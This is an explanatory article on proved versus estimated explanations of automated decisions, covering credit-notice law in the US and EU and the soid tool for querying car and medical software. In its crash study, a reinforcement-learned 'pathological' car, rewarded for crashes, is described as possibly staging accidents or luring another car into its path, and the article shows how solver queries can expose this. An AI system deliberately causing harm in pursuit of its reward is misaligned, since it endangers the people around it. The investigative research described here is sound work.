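# Formal and Post-Hoc Explanations of Software Behaviour in High-Stakes Decisions

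## What a formal explanation and a post-hoc explanation are

Lenders use software to decide who gets credit, and carmakers use it to steer cars. A customer, regulator or court may want to know why the software made a decision that hurt somebody. Computer scientists have two broad ways to answer. A *formal explanation* is a statement about what a program or model does, proved from its code or from an exact logical description of it. A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a learned model's output, produced after training by sampling the model, fitting a simpler model to it or generating text about it, without proof that the account matches the model. Both can reach a customer as the same English sentence, so the customer can't tell from the wording how far to rely on it.

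### A refused loan

Suppose a lender's software approves a loan if and only if B and (A or C), where A is an income above 40,000, B is no missed payment in two years, and C is more than three years in the job. An applicant fails all three conditions, so the software refuses the loan.

An engineer who has the rule can prove that the missed payment was enough by itself to force the refusal. The whole condition needs B, and B is false, so the condition is false whatever A and C are. No income, however large, would have changed the result. There is also a second proof, because the low income and the short job would together have forced a refusal even with a clean record. An applicant who hears only about the missed payment, and gets it removed from the record as an error, will therefore still be refused.

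An analyst without access to the rule can only submit applications and see the decisions. Suppose the analyst starts with the refused application and changes one item at a time. The software still refuses it with a higher income, a clean record, or a longer time in the job. These three tests suggest that none of the items mattered. The analyst then submits a few hundred invented applications with random values, sees approvals only among those with clean records, and reports that missed payments probably mattered most.

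The analyst's report matches the rule, but the procedure did not guarantee a match. Suppose the software also contained a forgotten branch that approves the lender's own staff regardless of their record, and that one invented application in 100,000 reaches it. A thousand random queries would miss the branch about 99 times in 100. The engineer working from the code would find it because the proof would fail, but an engineer working from the written policy would miss it too.

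### Programs, models, proofs and solvers

Because a program is a text, people can reason about it before any computer runs it. To do so they need to know its exact meaning, which is less obvious than it looks. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) prints two near-identical versions of the factorial function, one in OCaml and one in Haskell. For the factorial of 30, Haskell returns the correct 33-digit number, but OCaml returns a wrong 18-digit one because its ordinary integers cannot hold a number that large. A proof that assumed unlimited whole numbers would have certified both versions as correct.

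A learned model is a function whose behaviour comes from training on data. Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, describes the usual method, in which an optimisation procedure adjusts a function until it fits pairs of inputs and outcomes as well as it can. If the lender had trained a neural network on old loan files, the network might behave much like B and (A or C), but nobody would have written that condition down. Ordinary code still surrounds the model, and the fault may lie there. Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023), in *'Put the Car on the Stand'*, describe a hypothetical case in which a decision tree itself is correct, but the surrounding code misuses it and puts a patient in the wrong risk class.

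A specification is a precise statement of what a program should do, such as "refuse every applicant with a missed payment". Proving that a program meets its specification is called formal verification. Unlike a test, which checks only the inputs somebody tried, a proof applies to every input the specification covers. But *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) warns that a subtly wrong specification lets bugs survive and makes the proof inconsequential.

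Engineers often use a solver for proofs. A solver is a program that determines whether any values make a logical formula true and, if so, returns some. To prove that the software never approves an applicant with a missed payment, the engineer asks the solver to find such an applicant whom the software does approve. If the solver reports that none exists, the claim holds for every applicant. If it returns a counterexample, the engineer can enter those values into the software and confirm that it approves the applicant.

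An analyst who can see the software's inputs and outputs but not its internal workings has black-box access. Such an analyst can sometimes still be certain of the rule's results. Three yes-or-no inputs allow only eight kinds of applicant, so testing all eight produces a table as good as the rule, provided the software always gives the same output for the same inputs and uses no fourth input. With thirty yes-or-no inputs, a complete table would require more than a billion tests.

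### Two traditions and an awkward word

Bernardi and colleagues trace proofs about programs to Alan Turing's 1949 paper "Checking a large routine", which probably contains the first one. Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare supplied a general calculus for such proofs in 1967 and 1969. *Logic in Mathematics and Computer Science* (2024) gives its basic statement as {P} program {Q}, which means that if P is true beforehand and the program halts, Q will be true afterwards. The engineer's finding fits this form exactly, with "the applicant has a missed payment" for P and "the output is a refusal" for Q. The halting condition leaves a gap, because a program that runs forever satisfies any such statement. This line of work continues in Cedar, Amazon's language for rules about who may access what. Its developers verified a specification of the language and then tested that specification against the production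 code.

Work on explaining AI decisions goes back to the 1970s, but the current wave is more recent. The American defence research agency DARPA called for "explainable AI", or XAI, in 2016, according to *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026). The best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, use a model's outputs and ignore its implementation. Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, dates the logical alternative, formal XAI, to 2018 or 2019. Researchers in formal XAI apply the older practice of proof to learned models. They use solvers for collections of decision trees and verification tools for neural networks, according to *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026).

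The word "post-hoc" has several meanings. Tajouri and colleagues use it for an explanation that comes after training, as opposed to a by-design explanation, which comes with a model simple enough to read. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, distinguish explanations by their source. They call an explanation "post-hoc rationalisation" when it draws only on what an outside observer could see, and "introspective" when it comes from the process that made the decision. In everyday use, "post-hoc" just means "after the event".

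Formal explanations differ from post-hoc ones in that their claims are proved rather than estimated. Timing is a poor way to tell them apart, because a proof about a trained neural network also comes after training, and can come after the harm. In a scenario from Judson and colleagues, a self-driving car sees another car signalling a right turn and enters the intersection, but the other car goes straight and they collide. With the team's tool, soid, an investigator can ask whether a different signal could have kept the self-driving car from entering. The tool translates the car's code into logical formulas, and a solver finds the answer. This explanation is formal even though nobody asked for it until after the collision.

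An explanation can be proved correct without being useful. Sheh and Monteath point out that a dump of the computer's memory at every instruction is strictly a true account of any decision, but that no one could read it.

### What it takes to back a claim

Explanations of software mostly contain claims of three kinds, and they need very different support.

**Some change would alter the output.** The lender might tell the refused applicant: "With a clean record and an income of 45,000 you would have got the loan." Anyone with access to the software can confirm this by running it once on the changed application, which Buijsman calls the easiest route. In the notation of logic, with f for the software, v for the applicant and S for the set of inputs allowed to change, the claim is:

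∃x: x equals v outside S, and f(x) ≠ f(v)

One run is enough because the claim needs only one example. The run must use the same version of the software that made the decision, and the software must not answer at random. Finding a change that works may take many attempts, and a single run cannot show that no such change exists.

A confirmed example may also give very little information about the rest of the model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that could still be the true one. They proved that a counterfactual, a statement of what the software would have done on other inputs, is not informative if we know only that the model is a differentiable function. It becomes informative once there is a limit on how fast the model's output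 can change. Without such a limit, the applicant can trust the statement about 45,000 and still have no basis for predicting the decision at 50,000.

**These values always give this output.** The engineer's finding is of this kind: applicants with a missed payment always get a refusal. Now S holds the inputs that stay fixed:

∀x: if x equals v on S, then f(x) = f(v)

For a model that outputs a number, Marques-Silva adds a tolerance and treats two outputs as equal if they are close enough. A sufficient reason is a smallest set S of inputs that settles the output when fixed. Fixing S settles the output exactly when no change to the remaining inputs can alter it, so this claim is the negation of the earlier one. Judson and colleagues make the same distinction for their investigator, who can ask what the car *might* have done (∃) or what it *would* necessarily have done (∀).

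Successful test runs cannot prove that software always behaves a certain way unless they cover every case. If a thousand random applications with a missed payment are all refused, the analyst can say with 95 per cent confidence that the software would approve fewer than about three in a thousand applications drawn the same way. This is a useful but weaker claim about a particular population of invented applicants. Certainty requires a proof or a complete search, and it extends only to what was proved or searched. Mitsch notes in *Formal Artifacts as Explanations for System Correctness in Cyber-Physical Systems* that, for machines acting in the physical world, some gap always remains between the formal model and the real system, however detailed the model.

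**This input mattered most.** This claim has to be defined before it can be proved, because "mattered" has no agreed meaning. If an input matters when changing it by itself would have altered the decision, then none of the refused applicant's inputs mattered, as the analyst's first three runs showed. If an input matters more the less often the software approves people who share its value, then the missed payment mattered most. Across the eight possible applicants, the software approves none of those with a missed payment, a quarter of those with a low income and a quarter of those with a short job.

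That ranking can change too, even when the rule and the applicant stay the same. Suppose nobody in the lender's town with a low income has been in a job for more than three years. Approvals among real low-income applicants then fall to zero, and income ties with the missed payment. If the analyst keeps the low income but draws the other details from all applicants, some approvals return and income again ranks below the missed payment. Versions of SHAP differ on this choice, and Günther and colleagues list both options as natural and common.

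Once someone has defined the score, they can estimate it, or for some models compute it exactly and prove the result correct. But the proof would not show that the score measures what the applicant meant by asking what mattered.

### Explaining the refusal and justifying it

Suppose the applicant accepts the engineer's proof but asks why one missed payment in two years should be enough to refuse an application. The code does not contain the answer. Tajouri and colleagues distinguish an explanation, which describes how a decision came about, from a justification, which gives reasons why the decision is acceptable. In their loan example, "your income is below the threshold" explains the refusal, but the applicant may well ask who set the threshold and why. To answer, the lender has to discuss its credit policy and the danger of lending people more than they can repay.

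Designers of expert systems, an earlier generation of rule-based AI programs, faced the same problem. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), many of those systems merely put their rules into words. This proved inadequate, and developers began to add arguments for the decisions.

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, goes further, arguing that consumers need the justification and that technical explanation is an aid for engineers. He reasons that nobody expects a judge to hand over a record of firing neurons, so a bank should not hand over model weights. He is surely right that a list of weights helps no borrower. But the comparison overlooks that people can often check whether the reasons given for software's decision were the ones that decided the case, which nobody can do with a judge.

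That check matters because a justification can be persuasive but false. Tajouri and colleagues imagine a company that filters job applicants by address and says it wants to support the local economy, but the filter keeps out people from poorer districts. Only an accurate account of what the filter does would expose the false justification. Despite its title, *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) treats explanation as part of justification, which seems the safer view.

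Joining formal and post-hoc explanations is hard even where no learned model is involved. *Accountable Software Systems*, by Könighofer, Kroll and colleagues, records a 2023 seminar at which Denis Merigoux of Inria, a French research institute, described the 1995 COBOL program that computes France's housing benefits. The law behind the program requires the agency to publish a summary, and the agency had reduced some 300 pages to two. Junior caseworkers trusted the program completely. Senior caseworkers roughly understood its principles but could not connect what it did to the law that specified it, so, Merigoux found, they could not contest a result or trace an error.

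## What the law requires an explanation to say

American lenders must give "specific reasons", and European companies must give "meaningful information about the logic involved". Laws that entitle people to an explanation do not mention proofs or counterfactuals. Before answering, analysts must decide which piece of software made the decision, which of its inputs count, and which kind of claim the law requires. The claim could be that some change would have altered the output, that certain values always produce it, or that certain inputs mattered most.

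### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex or religion. Regulation B, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), implements the act. Its *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires a lender to notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must give the reasons or tell the applicant how to request them within 60 days. The statement of reasons "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s) for the adverse ...".

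A lender may not simply write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, so some correct formal explanations are inadequate as notices. If the code refuses everyone who scores below 600, an engineer can prove that a score of 580 forced the refusal, but the lender must still trace the refusal to the facts behind the score. Another statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders to disclose the key factors behind a credit score they used. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, that disclosure does not satisfy the duty to explain the refusal either.

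The comments require a lender's reasons to match the factors it "actually considered or scored" and to include every principal one. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can comply without telling the applicant what to change. For example, it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) gives an example of an inaccurate reason. A bank refused a mortgage to a non-permanent resident whose income was sufficient, because it could not tell whether the income would continue. The journal advised against citing "insufficient income" and suggested "unable to determine continuation or stability of income". Misleading variable names in software can cause the same error. An analysis may correctly find that a variable named "income" caused a refusal, but a notice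 citing insufficient income will still be false if the variable measures how steady the income is.

"Principal" calls for a claim about what mattered most, and the comments do not fix one definition. They describe two acceptable methods for scoring systems and allow any other with substantially similar results. Both methods compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average and report the largest shortfalls. One takes the average among applicants who only just passed, the other the average among all applicants. Suppose a scorecard has a pass mark of 65 and two factors:

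| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 20 | 38 | 34 |
| Income | 20 | 30 | 42 |

The applicant's largest shortfall is in payment record when compared with applicants who barely passed (18 points, versus 10 for income), but in income when compared with all applicants (22 points, versus 14 for payment record). A lender with two factors can list both. But according to the comments, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, so a lender with a dozen factors will leave some out, and which ones it omits can depend on the comparison group.

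The second method is close to SHAP. If a score is a sum of points, with sᵢ(xᵢ) the points for input i, then the version of SHAP that draws the other inputs from all applicants assigns that input

φᵢ = sᵢ(xᵢ) − average of sᵢ over all applicants

which is the shortfall with a minus sign. A neural network has no separate points for each input, so a lender that applies SHAP to one is extending the method beyond the systems for which the comments describe it. Whether the results are then "substantially similar" is a question the comments leave open.

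The CFPB once affirmed, in Circular 2022-03, that lenders owe the same reasons when they use complex algorithms, even ones they do not understand well. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) gave examples of reasons that would probably be inadequate: "insufficient projected income" when a model refused somebody because of their profession, and "purchasing history" when a lender cut a credit line because of where the customer shopped.

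The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The bureau called the withdrawals "not necessarily final", according to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, but it has told its staff not to rely on the circulars. The withdrawals had limited legal effect because the circulars were policy statements that imposed no legal requirements, and their main points came from official comments that remain in Regulation B. Those comments contain no exemption for complex models, so the bureau's old view still looks like the better reading.

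The bureau has also amended Regulation B, though not section 1002.9. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removes the "effects test", under which a neutral lending rule could be unlawful because it disadvantaged a protected group more than others. The amendment took effect on 21 July 2026, and the parties to a court challenge will file briefs until January 2027, according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* (2026). Lenders must still give the same reasons for a refusal, but under the amended regulation, an applicant who learns that a neutral-looking factor led to the refusal would now have to show that the lender intended it as a stand-in for a protected characteristic.

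### The "logic involved" in European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied in the European Union since May 2018. Article 15(1)(h) lets people ask a company whether it made an automated decision about them and, if so, obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and likely consequences of the processing. At a minimum, the right covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects.

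In lending, one company often calculates a score and another makes the decision. The scoring agency could then argue that it had decided nothing, and the bank could argue that its own staff had decided. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected the agency's argument in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21). As Górski recounts, the court treated scoring as an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on the result. The software to explain is then the agency's scoring program, with the person's data as its inputs. An explanation of only the bank's cut-off would leave out how that program produced the score.

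The CJEU addressed the content of the explanation on 27 February 2025 in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), better known as Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month after Dun & Bradstreet ran an automated credit check. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, and an Austrian court found that the company had failed to give her meaningful information about the logic, as the technology-law society SCL reports in *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025). The city of Vienna then declined to enforce that finding. A Vienna court asked the CJEU what she was entitled to receive, how she could check its accuracy, and what should happen if it contained trade secrets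 or other people's data.

The CJEU held that she could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The company must give this explanation in a concise and intelligible form, so it cannot just send a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or, as the Swiss data-law site datenrecht.ch also notes, a detailed description of every step. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation is meant to enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

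The words "actually applied" would rule out a post-hoc explanation that fits the outcome but misdescribes the computation. They would also rule out a formal explanation proved from a written policy that the running software does not follow. But the court did not ask for proof, and a company may use an estimate if it is accurate.

The court suggested that one way to comply is to tell people to what extent different data would have led to a different result. For the refused applicant, the lender could confirm with a single run that a clean record and an income of 45,000 would have brought approval. But "to what extent" seems to call for a threshold, which describes the result for every income above and below it. If a higher income can never turn an approval into a refusal, the lender can find the threshold by repeatedly halving the range, and seventeen runs are enough to find it to the euro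 between 0 and 100,000. If a higher income can cause a refusal, the software might approve at 45,000 and refuse at 50,000, and the lender would need a proof or a complete search to establish the result for every income.

A counterfactual alone may also not be enough. The person is entitled to learn which of their data the company used and how, and a counterfactual about income, for example, leaves out everything else the software read. It is safer to list the data used and give one or more counterfactuals.

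Companies cannot avoid the duty to explain by invoking trade secrets. Section 4(6) of Austria's Data Protection Act denied access, as a rule, where disclosure would endanger a business secret. The CJEU found this provision incompatible with the GDPR (see also datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*). A company that claims secrecy must show the disputed information to the supervisory authority or court, which decides case by case how much the person may see. Counterfactuals may reduce the conflict between explanation and secrecy, because a single one may reveal almost nothing about the rest of a model. Günther and colleagues count this as a weakness, but a company protecting a secret may welcome it.

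### Two newer European rights

EU member states have had to apply Directive 2023/2225 on consumer credit since 20 November 2026. When a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, Article 18(8) gives consumers the right to obtain from the creditor a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment, covering the logic and risks of the processing and its significance and effects on the decision. They can also state their point of view to the creditor and ask for a review.

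The word "involves" makes this right wider than the one in the GDPR. A bank that has a loan officer approve every automated recommendation may fall outside the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions, but it must still give an explanation under the directive. The bank may have to explain a score it bought from an agency. Górski points out that when several companies share the development and use of a model, each may know little about the others' parts because of technical problems or trade secrecy.

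The EU's AI Act contains two more duties. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to make it transparent enough for the deployer, such as a bank, to interpret its output. Article 13 gives a refused applicant no direct right, though a bank that cannot interpret a score will struggle to explain it. Article 86 lets a person affected by a decision require the deployer to explain, clearly and meaningfully, what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. It applies when the deployer bases the decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

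Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the right. Górski concludes that credit scoring therefore falls under Article 18(8) of the directive. If so, Article 86 would matter more to a rejected job applicant than to a refused borrower.

Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* describes an amending regulation, 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, which postpones the duties for high-risk systems. The law firm COBALT notes that for creditworthiness assessment these duties now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* specifies that the postponed requirements are those in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Article 13, in Section 2. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on this account it kept its original date and has applied since 2 August 2026.

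Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and Article 6, which defines them, is in Section 1 of Chapter III. A company that receives a request for an explanation today could argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027. The person asking could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list of systems in Annex III, and that lawmakers could have postponed the right explicitly if they had wanted to. The company's argument seems somewhat stronger, because Article 86 covers only "high-risk" systems on that list, but a court would have to settle the question.

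### From a legal duty to a question about software

An analyst can restate each duty as a question about a program and its inputs. The last column gives the form of claim that would answer that question.

| Duty | Who can claim it | Applies from | Question for the analyst | Form of claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B, section 1002.9 | Refused credit applicants | Already in force; CFPB version dates from 2011 | Which of the factors actually used counted most against this applicant? | These inputs mattered most |
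| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | People subject to solely automated decisions with serious effects | May 2018 | Which data did the software use, and what different data would have changed the result? | Some change would alter the output; a threshold also needs an "always" claim |
| Directive 2023/2225, Article 18(8) | Consumers whose credit assessment involves automated processing | 20 November 2026 | How did the software assess this person, and how far did its output determine the creditor's decision? | A change that would alter the output, plus an account of how the creditor used it |
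| AI Act, Article 13 | Deployers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for credit | What do the outputs mean, and when are they unreliable? | "Always" claims or measured error rates for the whole system |
| AI Act, Article 86 | People affected by decisions based on listed high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 on its face; perhaps no effect before 2 December 2027 | What part did the system play, and what were the main elements of the decision? | These inputs mattered most, plus an account of the procedure |

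Some of these answers come from outside the model. Even a complete proof about the software would not show whether a loan officer ever departs from its recommendation, because that is a fact about the bank.

### Two true reasons for one refusal

The lender in the loan example requires a clean payment record and either a high enough income or a long enough time in the job. The refused applicant has none of these, so the refusal has two sufficient reasons: the missed payment, and the low income combined with the short time in the job. Both are true, and a solver can find both using methods covered in the later discussion of learned models.

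Regulation B may not settle which explanation the lender must give. When a lender refuses someone because of a factor that triggers automatic denial, the comments require it to name that factor, and a missed payment is such a factor here. But the comments also require the reasons to reflect what the lender actually considered, which can depend on the order in which the program checks its conditions.

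Suppose one version of the program checks the payment record first, finds the missed payment, and refuses without reading the income or the time in the job. The notice should then cite the missed payment. A second version first checks whether the income is low and the time in the job short, finds that both are true, and refuses without reading the payment record. Its notice should cite income and length of employment. The two versions approve and refuse exactly the same people, so an analysis of only their inputs and outputs will find the same two sufficient reasons for the refusal in both cases. To write an accurate notice, the lender also needs to know which path the program took through its code.

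An applicant who receives the second notice may find a better-paid job, apply again and be refused for a missed payment that was on file all along. The lender can avoid this by having the program check every condition before it refuses, and then listing all three reasons, which is within the limit of four given in the comments for a useful notice.

A European lender that follows the CJEU's suggestion would write a different letter, telling the applicant what changes would reverse the refusal. Two minimal sets of changes would do so: a clean record with a higher income, or a clean record with a longer time in the job. These are the contrastive reasons, and again there are two true answers. But the missed payment appears in both, whichever condition the program checks first, so the applicant cannot overlook it. The lender's choice of which to mention also matters in practice, because the first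 requires a higher income, while the second may only require waiting until the missed payment passes the two-year limit and the applicant has been in the job longer.

None of the European provisions clearly obliges the lender to give both explanations. An applicant who hears only about the income may never learn that staying in the same job would also have worked. The court's test is whether the person can understand and challenge the decision, which is a good argument for giving both explanations when there are only two. With hundreds of inputs to a model, there may be far too many explanations to list, and someone would have to choose which ones to give.

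### Whether the law asks for a justification

Górski argues that these rights require more than any such account of the software. The Amsterdam appeal court and the Austrian Federal Administrative Court have asked for less, holding that companies only have to disclose aggregate weights, meaning how much each factor counts across all cases. Górski objects that income may carry half the weight in general while credit history decides a particular person's case. In SCHUFA, the Advocate General, who advises the CJEU, wanted companies to give both the general weights and the reasons for the individual result.

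Górski goes further than the Advocate General. He wants the creditor to set out the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and the argument connecting them. He relies partly on the wording of Article 18(8), which requires the explanation to cover "significance" and "effects" as well as "logic". He also cites guidelines endorsed by the European Data Protection Board, the body of EU data protection authorities, under which companies should state why they consider the categories of data pertinent and why a profile is relevant to the decision. He also argues that consumers cannot contest a decision without arguments to use against it.

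The legal wording supports Górski less than he suggests. The "significance and effects" in Article 18(8) are those of the automated processing on the decision, so a creditor can describe how much the software's output counted without defending its lending policy. The CJEU's phrase "actually applied" likewise concerns what happened to the person's data. The counterfactual the CJEU suggests is a technical explanation that an ordinary borrower can use, which weakens Górski's claim that technical explanations fail consumers. His rejection of raw formulas and weights has more support, since the CJEU also rejected bare formulas.

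In the United States, the comments to Regulation B require a lender to disclose the actual reason for denying credit, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness. Their example is "age of automobile". A lender that refuses someone because their car is old must say so, but need not explain why the car's age matters.

Górski's best support in the directive is probably Article 18(3), which he quotes for another purpose. It requires creditors to assess people on relevant and accurate information that is necessary and proportionate to the credit. A consumer who wants to argue that the age of a car is irrelevant needs a justification from the creditor for treating it as relevant. But the consumer must first learn that the software used the car's age, and only an accurate explanation can establish that. Whether a justification or an accurate explanation helps to overturn a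 refusal is a separate question that affects which kind a lender should produce.

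## Explaining a program by analysing its code

When a lender's program refuses an applicant, an accurate notice to the applicant depends on which conditions the program checked before refusing. An engineer who has the code and a record of the inputs can find these conditions by running the program again. That run will not show what the program would have done for other applicants, but the engineer can find out by translating the code into a logical formula and querying it with a solver. Investigators can use the same method on a car's control program after a crash.

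### From code to a formula

The engineer first finds the moment in the log when the program made its decision, then reads off the value of every input, for example a missed payment, an income of 31,000 and two years in the job.

Next comes symbolic execution, which means running the program on symbols instead of numbers. The engineer replaces the payment record, the income and the years in the job with m, y and t. When the program reaches a condition such as "income above 40,000", y might satisfy it or might not. The symbolic execution engine therefore follows both branches, and records for each one what must be true of y. It also asks a solver whether any input can reach the branch, and drops the branch if none can. A lending program that checks the payment record first has four paths:

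| Path | Condition on the inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | m (a missed payment) | Refuse |
| 2 | not m, and y > 40,000 | Approve |
| 3 | not m, y ≤ 40,000, and t > 3 | Approve |
| 4 | not m, y ≤ 40,000, and t ≤ 3 | Refuse |

Joined by "or", the four rows make a single formula, Π, which describes everything the program can do.

The engineer then states a question as a condition on the inputs, φ, and a behaviour, β. To ask whether everyone with a missed payment is refused, the engineer sets φ to "m" and β to "the output is a refusal". The solver searches for values that satisfy φ and Π but not β. Paths 2 and 3 require a clean record, and paths 1 and 4 end in a refusal, so no such values exist and the claim holds for every applicant.

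If the program also contained the forgotten branch that approves the lender's own staff, the engine would list it as a fifth path, however few applications reached it. The solver would return a staff member with a missed payment as a counterexample.

The main obstacle is the number of paths. Each additional yes-or-no condition can double it, and a loop can make it infinite. Judson and colleagues reduce the number by fixing most inputs at their logged values, so the engine follows only the paths that remain possible. They also limit how long the program may take to decide. This limit makes sense when investigating an accident, because a car that fails to decide in time to avoid a collision is also at fault.

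### Did, would and might

Judson and colleagues allow factual questions as well as "might" and "would" questions, and give a formula for each kind. Let F be the formula that sets every input to its logged value.

**A factual question** asks what the program did. Here φ fixes every input, and the solver must show that this formula is true for all values:

(φ ∧ Π) → β

Only one set of inputs satisfies φ, so an ordinary rerun would give the same answer. But β can also refer to variables inside the program. If the lending program stores the condition that triggered a refusal, the lender can ask about that variable and cite the right reason in its notice.

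**A "would" question** asks what the program does in every case that fits a description:

(φ ∧ ¬F ∧ Π) → β must be true for all values

**A "might" question** asks whether the program does something in at least one such case:

φ ∧ ¬F ∧ Π ∧ β must be true for some values

(Judson and colleagues use a longer but equivalent formula for "might".) The term ¬F excludes the actual event, so the answer concerns only alternatives to it. The solver returns a counterexample when a "would" claim is false and an example when a "might" claim is true.

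A "would" claim can also be true but useless because no applicant fits its description. For example, if an investigator mistakenly describes applicants whose income is below 30,000 and above 40,000, the solver will confirm both that the program would refuse all of them and that it would approve all of them.

Hardware verification engineers call a broader form of this problem vacuity, in which a specification passes although part of it has no effect on the result. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) cites experience at IBM, where about 20 per cent of specifications passed vacuously in the first runs on a new hardware design. Each vacuous pass pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment. An investigator can rule out an impossible description with one extra solver query that checks whether any case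 fits it.

### Three cars and one crash

In March 2024, Judson and colleagues presented soid, a tool that automates this method, at a symposium on computer science and law. Soid uses the engine KLEE-Float to execute C programs symbolically and the solver Z3 to answer the questions.

Their main test is the simulated collision between the self-driving car and another car that signalled a right turn but went straight. The self-driving car is at fault because it did not have the right of way, but how serious the fault is depends on why it moved.

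The researchers trained three versions of the car by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program's behaviour to earn a numerical reward. All three share the same C code, but the rewards differed:

- The *reasonable* car earned rewards for speed and heavy penalties for crashes. It paid no penalty for moving without the right of way if this was safe.
- The *impatient* car earned rewards only for speed.
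- The *pathological* car earned large rewards for crashes and small ones for speed. A car like this could stage accidents for insurance fraud.

In *soid*, by Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, all three versions of the car cause the same crash, but a fourth, trained to drive defensively, does not. The record of the crash therefore doesn't show which of the three caused it. A written rationale might not show this either, because "going straight seemed safe and brought the car closer to its destination" fits both the reasonable and the pathological car.

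Judson and colleagues proposed two questions to separate them. Could a different turn signal have kept the car where it was? And if the car had arrived first, and the other car had not been signalling, would it have waited, perhaps to lure the other car into its path? They expected the answers "yes, no" for the reasonable car, "no, no" for the impatient one and "no, yes" for the pathological one. These are the queries they ran and the results:

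| Query | Reasonable | Impatient | Pathological | Seconds | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the car decide to move? | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4.2 | 1 |
| Whatever the other car's signal, would it always move? | No | Yes | Yes | 7.7–7.8 | 3 |
| With some other signal, might it stay? | Yes | No | No | 7.7–7.8 | 3 |
| Whatever the signal, and with the other car anywhere in a range of positions, would it always move? | No | Yes | No | 166–220 | 19 |
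| In the same range, might it stay? | Yes | No | Yes | 139–280 | 19 |

The turn signal identifies the reasonable car, the only one that might have stayed. The range of positions then distinguishes the other two, because the impatient car always moves and the pathological car sometimes waits.

The position query is broader than the question it represents because it does not fix the signal, and the positions it allows include the other car's actual position. The reasonable car's "yes" to this query therefore follows from its answer about the signal and adds no information. That answer also cannot test the prediction that this car would not have waited if it had arrived first.

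The "yes" answer for the pathological car shows that it would wait at some other position, since no signal would have kept it still at the actual position. Waiting is consistent with an ambush, but a careful driver would also wait if another car were already in the way. To tell which explanation is right, the investigator has to look at the scenario the solver returned or narrow the query until it matches the question about arriving first.

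Training records could be better evidence of purpose, since a reward for crashes would be damning by itself. But they show what the developer rewarded, and a car may not have learned what its developer intended, whereas the solver's answers describe how the trained car behaves. Judson and colleagues leave it to courts and regulators to decide what such behaviour implies about the people responsible for it.

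The answers also cover only the car's decision. soid has no model of the surrounding traffic and holds the outside world fixed while the program decides, so proving that the car might have stayed does not prove that staying would have prevented the crash. An investigator can also enter circumstances that could never have arisen, and soid will not flag them.

### What the questions cost

Allowing a range of positions multiplied the number of paths by about six and the running time by roughly 20 to 35. Most of the extra time went into symbolic execution, not solving. Adding a third car that did not affect the decision kept the number of paths at three but doubled the time to about 16 seconds, because the formulas grew.

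Judson and colleagues report that "would" and "might" questions took nearly the same time. That is true for the turn signal, but for the range of positions, the "would" question about the pathological car took 166 seconds and the "might" question took 280, even though answering either one also answers the other.

A crash investigation can easily allow a few minutes for computing. But the simulated car makes only one decision, whether to move or stay, at a simple intersection. A production car's software is far larger, so these timings are a poor guide to how long it would take to analyse.

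### A correct model inside a faulty program

The second test is the medical case, in which the error is in the code around the learned model, not in the model itself. Judson and colleagues trained a decision tree on a standard diabetes dataset to class people as high or low risk. The program computes a person's body mass index (BMI) by dividing weight by height squared, then passes it to the tree. The calculation requires kilograms and metres, but the program receives pounds and inches.

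The error makes the BMI about 703 times too small. Someone who is 70 inches tall and weighs 250 pounds has a BMI of about 36, but the program computes 0.05. The tree correctly treats 0.05 as a very low BMI, and the program reports a low risk.

soid confirmed the logged result in 0.8 seconds. It then took 4.0 seconds to find that some other weight would have produced a high-risk result. Judson and colleagues conclude that the weight caused the classification and that the missing conversion contributed to it. A bare "yes" supports only the first part of that conclusion.

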